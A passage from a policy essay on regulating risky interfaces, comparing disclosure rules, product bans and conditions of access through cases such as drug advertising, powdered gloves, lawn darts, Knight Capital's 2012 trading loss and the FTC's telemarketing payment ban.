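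On 9 September 2025, Trump (2025), in *Memorandum on Addressing Misleading Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements*, told HHS to increase the amount of risk information in drug advertisements as far as the law permits. HHS announced the same day that the FDA would remove adequate provision, which it called a "loophole" dating from 1997. But Latham & Watkins trace the provision to 1969, and the FDA only explained in 1997 how to use it. HHS is right, though, that full product advertisements were rare on television before 1997.

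The planned rule, "Transparency in Direct-to-Consumer Advertising", appeared in the federal regulatory agenda in July 2026 with a target date of December, but the FDA had not published the proposal by the start of that month. The public typically has 60 to 90 days to comment after publication, so adequate provision is likely to remain available well into 2027.

The most important unknown, which Latham & Watkins raise, is whether broadcasters will have to include the same summary as magazines or a version written for broadcasting. A one-minute version might leave television advertising largely intact, but a ten-minute version would end it. According to Axios' *Trump plan could make drug ad safety warnings even longer* (2026), the administration says the change "does not constitute a ban". Levy and Wasserstein reply in *Coming Soon* (2026) that it could have the same effect by making commercials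 too long to afford. The two lawyers also quote the FDA's own advice on print advertisements, in which the agency strongly recommended against exhaustive lists and asked companies to focus on the most important risks. That advice applies even more to television, because viewers cannot reread a sentence or skip to the part that concerns them.

Supporters of drug advertising say that it informs patients and gets them to see a doctor. Surveys give the second claim some support. According to *Self-reported responsiveness to direct-to-consumer drug advertising and medication use*, between 10% and 35% of people in various surveys said they had discussed a condition or a drug with a doctor because of an advertisement. Some of those conversations will have led to a useful diagnosis, and others to an unnecessary drug.

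HHS points to the second group, citing a study in which exposure to commercials for cholesterol-lowering statins raised low-risk people's odds of starting the drugs by 16% to 22%. GAO found that prescriptions for the most heavily advertised drugs rose 25% between 1999 and 2000, compared with 4% for drugs with little advertising. But companies tend to advertise drugs that would sell well anyway. Retail pharmacy sales also rose 16% in both the United States and Canada in the year to April 2002, although GAO listed Canada among the countries that did not allow such advertising.

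Even if advertising does cause unnecessary treatment, reading out the whole summary is an odd remedy. A healthy person who hears every side effect of a statin still does not learn that they have little to gain from it. Vogt describes another concern, that companies advertise new drugs to millions of people before anyone has discovered their rare harms. The summary cannot include those harms until they are known. Three of the four problems that Trump's memorandum lists have little to do with missing risk information: drug advertisements encourage medication over lifestyle changes, intrude on the doctor-patient relationship, and favour expensive drugs over cheap generics.

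Those are reasons to restrict prescription drug advertising in any medium, which would be a content rule. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., previously advocated an outright ban, according to Latham & Watkins. Banning the ads only on radio and television would probably move more of the spending online, where space is plentiful but ads are not necessarily better. Rijo reports that 98% of 212 FDA warning letters concerned digital channels, mostly the drugs' own websites.

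### Other media with little room

The FTC took a stricter view of second channels in its 2013 guidance on online advertising. It told advertisers to put a necessary disclosure in the advertisement itself, close to the claim it qualified. They could use a link for details that did not fit, but usually not for information integral to the claim, such as an important cost or safety risk. The link had to be obvious and make clear what it led to, and advertisers were supposed to check how many people clicked it and change the link if too few did. If they could not make the disclosure adequately in either way, they were supposed to keep the advertisement off that platform. The FTC asked for suggestions for a new version in 2022 but does not appear to have replaced the guidance.

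The FDA followed a similar order in a 2014 draft on platforms with tight character limits, such as Twitter, where posts were then limited to 140 characters. A company had to state a drug's most serious risks in the same post as its benefit and link directly to a page about risks alone. In the FDA's invented example, a post for a memory drug had room for its name, its use, a warning about seizures and a link. A company that could not fit the benefit and the main risks in one post was supposed to reconsider using the platform. This approach fits the problem better than a ban on short posts because it could allow a post about a drug with one serious risk, even if a drug with five might not qualify.

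American consumer credit rules let radio and television advertisers provide some required disclosures by telephone. A lender that advertises certain terms of a car loan, such as the monthly payment, must normally also state the down payment, the repayment terms and the annual percentage rate. On air, the lender can instead state the annual rate and give a toll-free number for the rest. The number helps people compare loans early. Few listeners may call, but those who don't are still protected because the lender must provide the full cost in writing before the borrower is committed.

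When a medium has limited space or time, EU law divides the information a trader must give consumers by importance. Article 8(4) of the Consumer Rights Directive still requires the trader to provide five things through that medium before the contract is made: the main characteristics of the product, the trader's identity, the total price, the right to withdraw, and the contract's length and conditions for ending it.

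In *Walbusch*, a clothing company's leaflet mentioned the right to withdraw but did not include the standard form for using it. The EU Court of Justice held that even where space really is limited, the leaflet must explain the conditions, time limit and procedure for withdrawing, but the form itself can be provided elsewhere. This division is sensible because customers can find the form themselves, but only if they already know about the right.

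### Four conditions

These cases suggest four conditions for treating a second channel as a full substitute for a safeguard in the main one.

1. It arrives before the person is committed.
2. People use it. A source that hardly anyone opens protects hardly anyone, however complete it is.
3. It reaches the person at risk, in a language and form they can use. That person may not be the one who owns the account or the phone.
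4. If the person does not reach it, the transaction does not go ahead.

| Second channel | Before commitment | Used | Reaches the person at risk | Blocks the transaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug labelling by phone, print or website | Yes | By a minority | Usually | No |
| Talk with the prescriber | Yes | Yes, but risks may not come up | Yes | Only if there is no prescription |
| Toll-free number for a loan | Yes | Unknown | Yes | No |
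| Written loan terms | Yes | Everyone receives them, but not everyone reads them | Yes | Yes, lawful lending requires them |
| Link in a short online advertisement | Yes | Varies, so advertisers should measure it | Usually | No |
| Further details under Article 8(4) | Yes | Unknown | Usually | No |
| Dash Button notification | No | Too late to matter | The account holder, who may not have pressed the button | No |

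Only the written loan terms come close to meeting all four. The other arrangements can still be lawful and sensible, because most of them keep the most important information in the main channel and move only the rest. A regulator therefore has to decide which information people can safely miss. A withdrawal form can sit behind a link, but the main channel has to include the price and any warning that a drug is dangerous for people with a common heart condition.

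An optional second channel adds little if few customers open it. Suppose a share *m* of customers learn a fact from the main channel, a share *u* of the rest open the second channel, and a share *c* of those who open it understand the fact. The total share who know the fact is then *m* + (1 − *m*) × *u* × *c*. If 40% learn the price from a voice call, 10% of the rest open a link, and 90% of those understand the price, the total rises to about 45%. If nobody can complete the order without opening the link, *u* becomes 100% and the total reaches 94%, enough for the 90% pass mark suggested earlier for price. In practice, *c* would probably fall, because people who have to open a page are less interested in it than people who choose to. The regulator should measure *u* and *c* in a trial with real customers instead of assuming them.

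EU law already allows a block of this kind. Member states can rule that a consumer who receives an offer by telephone is bound only after signing it or sending written consent. Some of the burden falls on customers who want to buy quickly and on those who have no smartphone or cannot easily read, so a seller may need to offer a letter or a second call as well. A second channel is probably too much trouble for a €10 grocery order with free returns, and a spoken price would be enough. For a loan or an investment, a day's delay is a small inconvenience to most customers compared with years of payments they did not understand.

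## Ask whether a label or a redesign would cure the fault

If no second channel can supply what an interface lacks, the manufacturer may still be able to change the product. A new label is usually the cheapest change, but a new design tends to protect more people. Two American laws require an agency to consider such changes before it bans a product. Attempted bans under these laws show how difficult it is to prove that no change would work.

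### Two legal tests for a ban

Section 516 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, titled *Banned devices* in the U.S. Code, lets the FDA ban a medical device that presents "substantial deception or an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury". If the FDA decides that a label could correct the problem, it must first tell the manufacturer in writing what to change and by when, and it can start a ban only if the manufacturer fails to comply. The FDA can therefore justify a ban by finding either that no label would work or that the manufacturer did not add one that would, but only the first finding amounts to structural incapacity.

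*Banned Devices* (Code of Federal Regulations, 1999) defines a risk as substantial if it is important, material or significant compared with the device's benefit to public health. To decide whether the risk is also unreasonable, the FDA compares the device with the alternatives doctors already use. The agency must consider all available data, but it does not have to prove that the device has injured anyone.

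The FDA can demand data from the manufacturer, normally within 30 days, and may consult a panel of experts. It then publishes a proposal that explains why a label would not be enough, and accepts comments for at least 30 days before it decides. If the danger is serious enough, the proposal can take effect on the day of publication, and FDA (2015) clarified that people can then ask for an informal hearing. Anyone harmed by a final ban has 30 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court, which can uphold the ban only if the record as a whole contains "substantial evidence" for it. People can also petition the FDA to lift a ban if the conditions that justified it no longer apply.

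The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates most household goods, must meet a different test. Section 8 of the Consumer Product Safety Act lets it ban a product that presents an unreasonable risk of injury if "no feasible consumer product safety standard" would adequately protect the public. A standard can set performance requirements as well as require warnings, so the CPSC must also find that a redesign would not be enough. Section 516 mentions only labels, although the FDA's comparison with alternatives partly addresses redesign.

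The U.S. Code's *Procedure for consumer product safety rules* allows the CPSC to begin with an early notice that describes the risk and the possible ways of regulating it. According to a CPSC overview, the agency must then analyse costs and benefits, alternatives, public comments and any relevant voluntary standard. In another CPSC rule, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, the agency found that the benefits bore a reasonable relationship to the costs and that the rule was the least burdensome one that would adequately reduce the risk. Opponents can challenge a CPSC ban in an appeals court, which again looks for substantial evidence.

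The CPSC's test is the better model for an interface because some faults, like the Dash Button's changing price, need a redesign instead of a label.

### Powdered gloves

The FDA has rarely used its power to ban devices. Before 2016 it had banned only artificial hair fibres implanted in the scalp, which could cause serious infections. According to FDA's *Medical Device Bans*, the fibres neither stimulated hair growth nor concealed baldness. The agency's second ban covered powdered medical gloves.

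Manufacturers dusted gloves with cornstarch to make them easier to put on. FDA's *Banned Devices; Proposal To Ban Powdered Surgeon's Gloves, Powdered Patient Examination Gloves* (2016) describes how the powder can inflame the airways. Inside the body, it can also cause granulomas (tissue that forms around foreign particles) and adhesions (bands of scar tissue). On natural latex gloves, the powder picks up latex proteins and carries them into the air when someone puts the gloves on or takes them off. People nearby can then develop a latex allergy.

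The FDA rejected a warning label for two reasons. First, patients often do not know which gloves their doctor is wearing, and a nurse across the room may breathe in the powder without seeing the box. The label therefore lacks reach, in the sense used earlier for testing interfaces. Second, a warning does not stop the powder from spreading. A patient who had read the label before surgery could still get powder in the wound.

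In *Banned Devices; Powdered Surgeon's Gloves, Powdered Patient Examination Gloves, and Absorbable Powder* (2016), the FDA rejected requests to ban all latex gloves, because unpowdered latex mainly affects people who touch the glove and the already required allergy warning was enough. Patients do not read that warning either, but a patient who knows about the allergy can tell the nurse, who can read the box and choose another glove. Telling the nurse does not help with powder already in the air from someone else's gloves.

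The FDA changed its mind about banning powdered medical gloves because of the alternatives. In 1997 it knew about the main risks but preferred labels and limits on powder to a ban. At the time, manufacturers who avoided powder mostly used a chlorine treatment that could weaken gloves if done badly, and gloves with a polymer coating cost more. The FDA feared a shortage and estimated that a ban could cost almost $64 million a year more than its preferred approach. By 2010, however, about 93% of medical workers had switched to unpowdered gloves, and the FDA later found no difference in average price between powdered and unpowdered gloves.

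Germany banned powdered latex gloves in health care in 1998. Suspected cases of work-related latex allergy there fell by almost 80% between 1996 and 2002, which suggests that the United States could have acted sooner. But even without an American ban, reports to the FDA of problems with medical gloves fell from a peak of 783 in 1999 to fewer than 100 a year from 2003 onward. Better gloves and greater awareness probably prevented much of the harm before the FDA acted.

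In *Banned Devices; Ban Powdered Surgeon’s Gloves, Powdered Patient Examination Gloves*, the economic analysis for the final rule, FDA predicted that the market might take another ten years or more to eliminate powdered gloves. It also estimated the benefit of preventing latex allergies sooner.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical workers exposed to powdered latex gloves | 272,300 | 272,300 |
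| Chance of an allergic reaction each year | 0.01% | 1% |
| Reactions each year without a ban | 27 | 2,723 |
| Reactions a ban would prevent each year | 20 | 2,058 |
| Value of preventing one reaction | $419 | $1,244 |
| Benefit each year | $8,380 | $2.56 million |

The FDA's total was much larger, at most $26.8 million to $31.8 million a year, so more than 90% of it must come from the other benefit in the analysis, fewer infections after surgery, which the FDA described as rare. The estimate of exposed workers is also doubtful. It uses the 2010 share of workers still around powdered gloves, 7%, although the same market research had projected 2% for 2015. With the later figure, the allergy benefit would shrink by about 70%. The case for the ban still holds, because the FDA expected it to cost society nothing and even a small benefit would have been enough.

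A few users did stand to lose from the ban. Two commenters said that people with hyperhidrosis, or excessive sweating, had trouble putting on unpowdered gloves. The FDA cited a laboratory study in which volunteers could easily put on some unpowdered latex gloves with wet hands. This is a fair answer, though wet hands in a laboratory are not quite the same as hands that sweat throughout a shift.

Other commenters objected that the evidence was out of date, because older gloves could contain 400 milligrams of powder or more and newer ones contained less. The FDA answered with a study of Greek root-canal specialists from 2006 to 2012, in which powder accounted for most skin reactions, and a 2013 experiment in which powdered gloves gave rats more adhesions after surgery. It added that it knew of no report showing that gloves with less powder were safer. That is a weak argument, since perhaps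 nobody had looked, but the two studies answer the objection directly.

### Lawn darts

A warning can also fail when the buyer sees it. Lawn darts were heavy darts with metal points that players threw underarm at a ring on the grass. A 1970 federal rule allowed shops to sell them as a game for adults if the packaging carried a warning and the shops kept them out of toy departments. But children played with the darts at home. Over eight years, American emergency rooms treated about 6,100 people for lawn dart injuries, most of them aged 15 or younger. In 1987 a dart killed seven-year-old Michelle Snow in California, and her father campaigned for a ban. The CPSC banned lawn darts in December 1988, after linking them to the deaths of three children.

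Some sellers had ignored the 1970 rule, which made it look weaker than it was. Inspections and fines could have dealt with those sellers, but could not have stopped a child from taking a lawfully sold set out of the garage. Only injuries from lawfully sold sets show that the warning and the sales restriction could not work. A regulator who also counts injuries from unlawful sales will exaggerate the case for a ban.

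Blunt tips would have made the darts safer, but the point of the game was to stick them in the ground, which blunt darts could not do. The CPSC therefore defined the banned product by its elongated tip and the way it lands. Companies could still sell throwing games whose pieces had rounded, weighted ends, and later did. People may call this a ban or a compulsory redesign, depending on how much of the original game they think survived.

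### Remove the hazard, guard against it, then warn

Safety engineers prefer to remove a hazard through design. If they can't, they guard people against it, and they use warnings for whatever danger remains. The international machinery standard ISO 12100 follows this order, and the American military's safety standard has a more detailed version. A guard still works when the user is tired or distracted, although it can break or someone can take it off. A warning works only if people notice it, understand it, remember it and can act on it. If 90% of people succeed at each step, and the steps are independent, the warning protects only about 66% of people.

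For the Dash Button, a fixed price would have removed the hazard, and a price display would have guarded against it. A sticker saying "prices may change" would only have warned customers, without telling them what they were about to pay.

Hospitals offer a good example of removing a hazard. For decades, many feeding tubes, drips and epidural lines (which deliver drugs near the spine) used the same small connector, the Luer, so a nurse could attach a feeding tube to a line into a vein. Some patients died after liquid food entered their blood. Hospitals tried labels, colour codes and training, and told staff to trace every tube back to the patient before connecting it. These measures all depended on staff being careful at a busy bedside, sometimes in the dark.

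The International Organization for Standardization then developed the ISO 80369 series, which gives connectors different shapes for different uses so that the wrong tubes generally don't fit together. California backed this approach with a law that, in stages from 2016, prohibited hospitals from using intravenous, epidural or feeding connectors that fit a port of the wrong type, except in emergencies when the prohibition would interfere with care. Legislators postponed some of the deadlines because suitable connectors weren't ready. The law removed a dangerous physical interface without taking away the treatments that depended on it.

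Redesign had its own problems. During the changeover, hospitals needed adapters that restored some of the compatibility that had caused the mistakes. The new feeding connector could hold enough extra liquid to affect very small doses for babies, so manufacturers had to make a special syringe tip. A regulator should therefore test the fix as carefully as the original product. The FDA took this care in 1997, when it worried that chlorine would weaken gloves.

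### Shock devices and disputed benefits

Powder-free gloves do nearly the same job as powdered ones. Agreeing on a substitute is much harder for the electrical stimulation devices that staff at the Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Canton, Massachusetts, use on people who injure themselves or attack others. Electrodes on the person's skin deliver a shock, which is meant to interrupt the behaviour or discourage the person from repeating it. In 2026, 54 of the institution's 347 residents received some form of shock treatment, according to PureSource News.

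The FDA says that the devices can cause pain, burns, depression, anxiety and symptoms of post-traumatic stress, and can make self-injury worse. They can also malfunction and give unintended shocks. Some wearers have disabilities that make it hard to report pain or give consent. A label might help staff use the devices more carefully, but it would not give wearers a way to refuse.

FDA's *Banned Devices; Electrical Stimulation Devices for Self-Injurious or Aggressive Behavior* (2020) banned the devices for these two uses. MedTech Dive reported that similar devices for other purposes, such as quitting smoking, stayed legal. The centre and some residents' families went to court, and in July 2021 a federal appeals court in Washington overturned the ban. According to Disability Scoop's *Court Won’t Reconsider FDA Ban On Shock Devices For Those With Disabilities* (2021), the judges held that the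 FDA could ban a device, but could not ban it for one purpose while allowing it for others. The court refused to reconsider the case that December.

Under the ruling, the FDA would have had to ban devices for smokers as well to protect the centre's residents, without comparable evidence against those devices. Congress fixed this in December 2022 by changing section 516 to let the FDA ban a device for "one or more intended uses". It also specified that a device is not legally marketed when someone intends it for a banned use, so doctors' general freedom to use legally marketed devices as they see fit no longer covers banned uses. Without similar wording, a regulator might be unable to stop a voice agent from selling mortgages without also stopping it from booking taxis.

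The FDA proposed the ban again in March 2024 and took comments until 28 May (ACL, *FDA Proposes New Ban of Electrical Stimulation Devices*, 2024). It estimated that about 50 people had treatment plans that included the devices (RAPS, *FDA tries again to ban electroshock devices*). A federal agenda listed the final rule for May 2026 (Disability Scoop, *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices*, 2026), but in June the ban was still only a proposal, and the centre could go on using the devices.

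Glenda Crookes, the centre's executive director, acknowledges that a two-second shock is painful. She says the centre must get approval from the resident's family and a judge before it uses the device. Parents who support the treatment have argued that it is a last resort after drugs, restraint and other programmes failed, and that it stopped their children from doing things that could have blinded or killed them. They say a ban would return some residents to heavy sedation or constant restraint, which also cause serious harm.

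Disability groups reply that painful shocks are not treatment. According to comments that Disability Rights California supported, there is no reliable evidence of long-term benefit, and no other American programme uses the devices, even for people with the most complex needs. The last point matters most, because other institutions must be caring for at least some people with similar behaviour. This makes the parents' claim that nothing else works much less likely to be true in general, but it does not prove that each of the 54 residents would do as well elsewhere.

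Better evidence would come from following residents for a year or more after their shocks stop and recording their injuries, medication and time in restraint. A judge's approval does not settle the medical question, because the judge needs the same evidence. The 2020 rule gave people already using the devices about six months to move to other treatment if they had a doctor's transition plan. That is a sensible precaution when a ban might harm a few of the people it is meant to protect.

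### When to accept that there is no cure

A regulator who says that an interface has no cure should be able to show four things:

1. The harm comes from a particular feature, and not from sellers breaking an existing rule.
2. The best available label or warning fails when the people at risk try the product, including people who never see the packaging.
3. No practical redesign passes the same tests without creating a comparable danger.
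4. The people who would lose the product have a workable alternative, or the harm is serious enough to justify their loss.

In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency banned most products containing asbestos, a mineral fibre that causes cancer. An appeals court overturned most of the ban two years later, although nobody seriously disputed that asbestos was dangerous. The court found that the agency had not properly examined measures short of a ban or given enough weight to the dangers of substitutes, such as those used in car brakes. An agency that wants to ban voice-only loan sales would likewise need to explain why it rejected a compulsory text message or a slower confirmation.

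Weak evidence can also get a ban overturned. In 1982 the CPSC banned a foam insulation that released formaldehyde, but an appeals court overturned the ban the next year. The CPSC had based its estimate of the cancer risk largely on one rat experiment, and many of its air measurements came from homes whose occupants had already complained. A regulator of AI products could make a similar mistake by testing only the agents that customers complain about.

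Evidence about AI products will also age faster than evidence about gloves. The FDA took nine months to turn its glove proposal into a final rule, and it had still not finalized its second shock-device proposal after more than two years. A company might replace the model behind a voice agent several times in that time. The regulator should therefore repeat its main tests on current products shortly before the ban takes effect. If it has good evidence of harm but does not yet know whether a cure exists, a temporary pause, such as the moratorium on chatbot toys proposed in California, is easier to defend than a permanent ban.

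Average results can hide a large loss to a small group. Suppose a ban on voice-only ordering saves 100,000 customers €5 each a year but costs 300 blind customers €2,000 each, because they must pay for help with an inaccessible website. The total loss of €600,000 exceeds the gain of €500,000, even though more than 99% of the people affected are better off. Before imposing the ban, the regulator could consider an exemption or require an accessible alternative, and it should test either with the people who would depend on it.

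## Choose between a ban and a condition of access

If a control would fix the problem, a regulator can require it as a condition of access and leave the interface open. This works only if companies install the control, keep it running and let inspectors test it. A ban avoids most of that work, but it takes the interface away from people who would have used it safely. Two American financial rules each closed a fast route with weak protection, the one for stock trading by setting a condition of access and the one for telephone sales by imposing a ban.

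### Naked access to stock exchanges

Only registered brokers can be members of an American stock exchange, so everyone else has to trade through a broker. The broker sends orders under its own identifier and is legally responsible for all of them. Traditionally, a customer's order passes through the broker's systems before it reaches the exchange, and the broker's software can block a mistake.

By 2010 some brokers were letting hedge funds and other customers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identifier. Traders called this *naked access* if no automatic filter checked the orders first. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, found that some of these brokers relied on customers' assurances that they had their own controls. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010),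 a broker could be unaware of the trading under its name and unable to stop it.

Customers gained speed, lower costs and more secrecy for their trading strategies. The consultancy Aite Group estimated in 2009 that naked access accounted for 38% of daily US share trading volume.

The same speed created the danger. The SEC gave the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

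The SEC voted unanimously for Rule 15c3-5 on 3 November 2010, according to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Final Rule Regarding Risk Management Controls for Broker-Dealers*. Brokers had to comply with most of it by July 2011. Since then, orders have had to pass through automatic controls before they reach the exchange, and the broker, not the customer, must have charge of those controls. (A broker can hand some of them to a customer that is itself a registered broker.) The controls must reject an order that:

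- would take the customer past a credit limit, or the broker past a limit on its own capital
- has an implausible price or size, or looks like a duplicate
- involves a security that the customer or broker may not trade
- breaks another rule that applies before an order goes in, such as a trading halt.

Some firms wanted the limits to count only completed trades. The SEC refused, because a fast program can commit a broker to far more than the broker can afford before the first trades are reported. But it did let brokers discount orders that were unlikely to go through. If a customer had $10 million of orders outstanding and a reliable model predicted that 5% would result in trades, the broker could count them as $500,000.

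The SEC did not need to ban fast trading, because the harm came from the missing filter. A licensed broker was already responsible for every order, could install the filter and had to open its records to inspectors. Some firms asked the SEC to apply the rule only to naked access, arguing that ordinary brokers posed less risk. The SEC replied that a computer fault or a typing error can happen whenever a broker trades, including when it trades for itself. Less than two years later, a broker's own software malfunctioned, as the SEC had warned could happen.

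### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares. Rule 15c3-5 covered the firm, but a ban on naked access alone would not have, because Knight sent its orders through its own systems. The following account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

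The New York Stock Exchange started a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012. Knight had written new code for its router, the program that splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to the market. The new code reused a switch that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete, without retesting the function.

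| Time | Events |
|---|---|
| From 27 July | A technician copies the new code to seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody checks the eighth. |
| 1 August, 8:01 am | An internal system starts sending staff emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 before the market opens, and nobody acts on them. |
| 9:30 am | The market opens. The eighth server runs Power Peg, which keeps sending orders because it cannot tell when to stop. Senior staff see a large position building up. |
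| The next 45 minutes | Engineers look for the fault while the router keeps trading. In one attempt to fix it they remove the new code from the other seven servers, which then start running Power Peg too. |
| About 10:15 am | Knight stops the orders. |

The router had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, averaging about 89,000 trades and 8.8 million shares a minute. Knight now held $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short $3.15 billion of others. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million per minute of trading.

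One of Knight's controls blocked orders priced more than 9.5% away from the market, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening for the day's first auction, as the 212 orders did. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, which Knight would have passed in about a second at that morning's average pace. But Knight had not connected the limit to the router, so exceeding it did not stop the orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits either, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Someone had to know the limit, notice the breach and decide to shut the router down, and Knight had no written procedure for that decision.

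If a regulator had asked Knight whether it had a position limit, Knight could truthfully have said yes. Knight's own compliance staff made the mistake of reviewing only existing controls. They listed these and confirmed that each worked as intended, but did not ask what would happen if the router malfunctioned. They had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million, but Knight fixed that fault without looking for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

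An inspector would have learned more by feeding a runaway stream of orders into a copy of the system and timing how long the system took to stop. This test does not require anyone to predict the fault, just as Knight could have built a working limit without knowing about the eighth server.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under the rule (SEC 2013). Other brokers probably examined their own routers because of Knight's trading loss, which was much larger than the settlement.

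### Payment methods barred from telephone sales

The FTC faced a different problem in telephone sales, where the people it most wanted to control were criminals. The FTC's *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2015) bars telephone sellers from taking payment by four methods:

- a *remotely created check*, which the seller makes out with the customer's account number and without the customer's signature
- a *remotely created payment order*, an electronic version that never exists on paper
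- a *cash-to-cash transfer*, in which the customer hands over cash at one office and the recipient collects cash at another
- a *cash reload code*, which the customer buys in a shop and reads to the caller, who uses it to put the money on a prepaid card.

All four lacked protections that customers have when they pay by card or by debit through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network American banks use for direct debits and wages.

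| Payment method | Monitoring for fraud | Rights after an unauthorised payment |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card, by telephone | Card networks track each seller's disputed charges | The customer owes nothing and can withhold payment during a dispute |
| ACH debit | Banks must investigate a seller if 0.5% of its debits come back as unauthorised | Liability is limited, and the bank has deadlines for investigating and returning the money |
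| Remotely created check | No central monitoring, because banks cannot tell these from other checks | The customer is not liable in principle, but the bank may allow only 14 days to report it and need not refund the money while it investigates |
| Cash transfer or reload code | Each provider watches only its own network | None in most cases once the recipient has the money |

The FTC's case against Sun Bright Ventures shows why monitoring matters. The company allegedly posed as part of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, and used the bank details it obtained to take money from thousands of people. Banks and customers returned about 68% of its payments overall, and those returned as unauthorised made up 28% of the total. The average unauthorised rate for ACH debits was 0.03%, so a seller like this would have stood out at once on the ACH network. Some companies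 that process payments for sellers allegedly urged fraudulent clients to switch to remotely created checks to avoid being noticed this way.

The FTC had already tried a condition of access. In 1995 it proposed that sellers get written permission before using such a check. Many companies objected and showed that honest sellers relied on the method and had few alternatives. The FTC cited GEICO and Citicorp among the businesses that used it. It therefore settled for any one of three kinds of proof: a signed authorisation, a recording of the customer agreeing, or a written confirmation sent before the charge.

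Fraudsters ignored this requirement or used it against their victims. An 82-year-old man disputed two checks to Sun Bright of about $448 each, and his bank refunded him. A few months later the bank reversed the refund because it had received a recording of him apparently agreeing to the payments. The man said the recording was false. In it he confirmed that he was between 18 and 75, and the seller was a woman, although he had spoken to a man. Such recordings are even weaker evidence now that software can imitate a voice.

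### How the FTC weighed harm against benefit

To ban a practice as unfair, the FTC must find that it causes substantial harm, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the harm, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The FTC relied mostly on court cases to show harm. Federal agencies alleged that Wachovia held accounts for processors that deposited more than $418 million in remotely created checks for fraudulent telemarketers. Nearly a million people lost $172 million in one of these schemes, and the authorities recovered about $50 million for them. The FTC also counted $1.4 billion in reported losses through wire transfers from 2012 to 2014, but this figure is less useful because the complaints were unverified and covered other kinds of transfer and fraud.

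Customers could not avoid the harm by choosing a safer payment method, because once the caller had an account number, the caller decided how to use it. Warnings did little for people paying in cash. Green Dot, the largest provider of reload codes, told the Senate that elderly victims ignored the warnings on its packaging because they believed the caller.

The benefits had shrunk since 1995. Cards then accounted for less than 15% of consumer transactions, but by the time of the ban 97.1% of consumers had some kind of payment card. Only one telemarketing firm, InfoCision, wrote to oppose the new proposal. It called the methods "extremely important" to legitimate businesses and charities but gave no figures. Honest sellers had defended the same checks in detail 20 years earlier, so this lack of detailed opposition is fairly good evidence that the benefits had shrunk. It does not prove that no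 small firms used the methods, because small firms seldom answer consultations.

Banks and payment companies had stronger objections. A trade body for check clearing estimated that banks handled 258 claims a day about unauthorised remotely created checks, out of 2.04 million deposited, or about one in 7,900. The FTC answered that the estimate left out checks that banks had returned automatically and victims who never noticed or complained. Even an accurate estimate would have combined telephone sales with insurance premiums and late credit card bills. A payment method can be safe on average and still be used mainly for fraud in one kind of sale. The FTC therefore did not restrict those other uses.

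The FTC was right to treat the payment route as part of the harm, because the same lie costs the victim much less if the bank can reverse the payment. The American Bankers Association had argued that only the caller's lie caused the harm.

Money transfer providers warned that they could not tell a payment to a telemarketer from one to a relative, and might have to question every customer, which would most burden people without bank accounts. The FTC thought this risk was small because a provider is liable only if it knows, or deliberately avoids knowing, that it is helping a seller break the rule.

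Three commissioners voted for the ban. The fourth, Ohlhausen (2015), thought it premature, as she explained in *Separate Statement of Commissioner Maureen K. Ohlhausen, Dissenting in Part*. She relied on the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which wanted every bank to report customers whose checks were returned unusually often. Such reports would have directly addressed the lack of monitoring and made figures like Sun Bright's hard to miss, but the FTC has no authority over banks and could not require them. The majority replied in the FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2015) that attempts to make these checks traceable had made little progress in a decade. The FTC therefore chose a ban partly because its powers were limited, as well as because the checks were flawed.

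The ban took effect on 13 June 2016 and also covers telephone appeals for charity, according to NCLC's *FTC Bans Telechecks, Other Abusive Payments in Telephone Sales*. It was still in place after the FTC amended the rule in 2024. It appears to have lasted ten years, since the section the FTC added it to was still in force in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Abusive telemarketing acts or practices* page.

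### Did fraudsters switch to other methods?

Opponents predicted that criminals would just find another way to take the money. Criminals had switched methods before. In complaints to the National Consumers League, reload codes rose from 1% of payments in telemarketing fraud in 2009 to 8% in 2012. The three main providers then replaced the codes with a system in which customers swipe their own card at the till, and had finished by the time the FTC adopted its ban.

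Gift cards became popular with scammers next. In FTC complaint data, the share of fraud victims who paid with a gift or reload card rose from 7% in 2015 to 26% in the first nine months of 2018. A caller can use a gift card number much as he used a reload code, but the ban does not mention gift cards. The timing suggests that some fraud moved to gift cards, although the providers' own changes may have caused more of the shift than the ban did.

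The FTC expected some fraudsters to switch payment methods and hoped they would move to ones with better monitoring, not to gift cards. A rule that let telephone sellers use only methods with a right to dispute a payment would have excluded gift cards from the start. That rule would have been a condition of access, based on the safeguard customers needed instead of a list of the methods that lacked it.

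Neither a ban nor a condition of access stops a criminal who ignores it. But a ban gives the authorities a simpler case against the payment processors who help him, and it lets them tell the public that any telephone seller who asks for the banned payment method is breaking the law.

Whether the ban reduced total losses is still unclear. Because it applies to telephone sales and not to online ones, a researcher could compare losses from the two before and after June 2016. The ban probably helped if losses through the barred methods fell only in telephone fraud and total telephone losses also fell relative to online losses. If only the payment method changed, the ban mostly shifted losses to other methods.

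### Six instruments compared

Regulators have other options besides a ban and a condition of access.

| Instrument | Favoured when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Harm is severe or irreversible, a good substitute exists, and controls are hard to check | Careful users lose the interface too |
| Condition of access | The interface is valuable and inspectors can test the control cheaply | The control may exist only on paper |
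| Cap on spending or speed | Faults are hard to prevent but easy to notice | Small losses continue |
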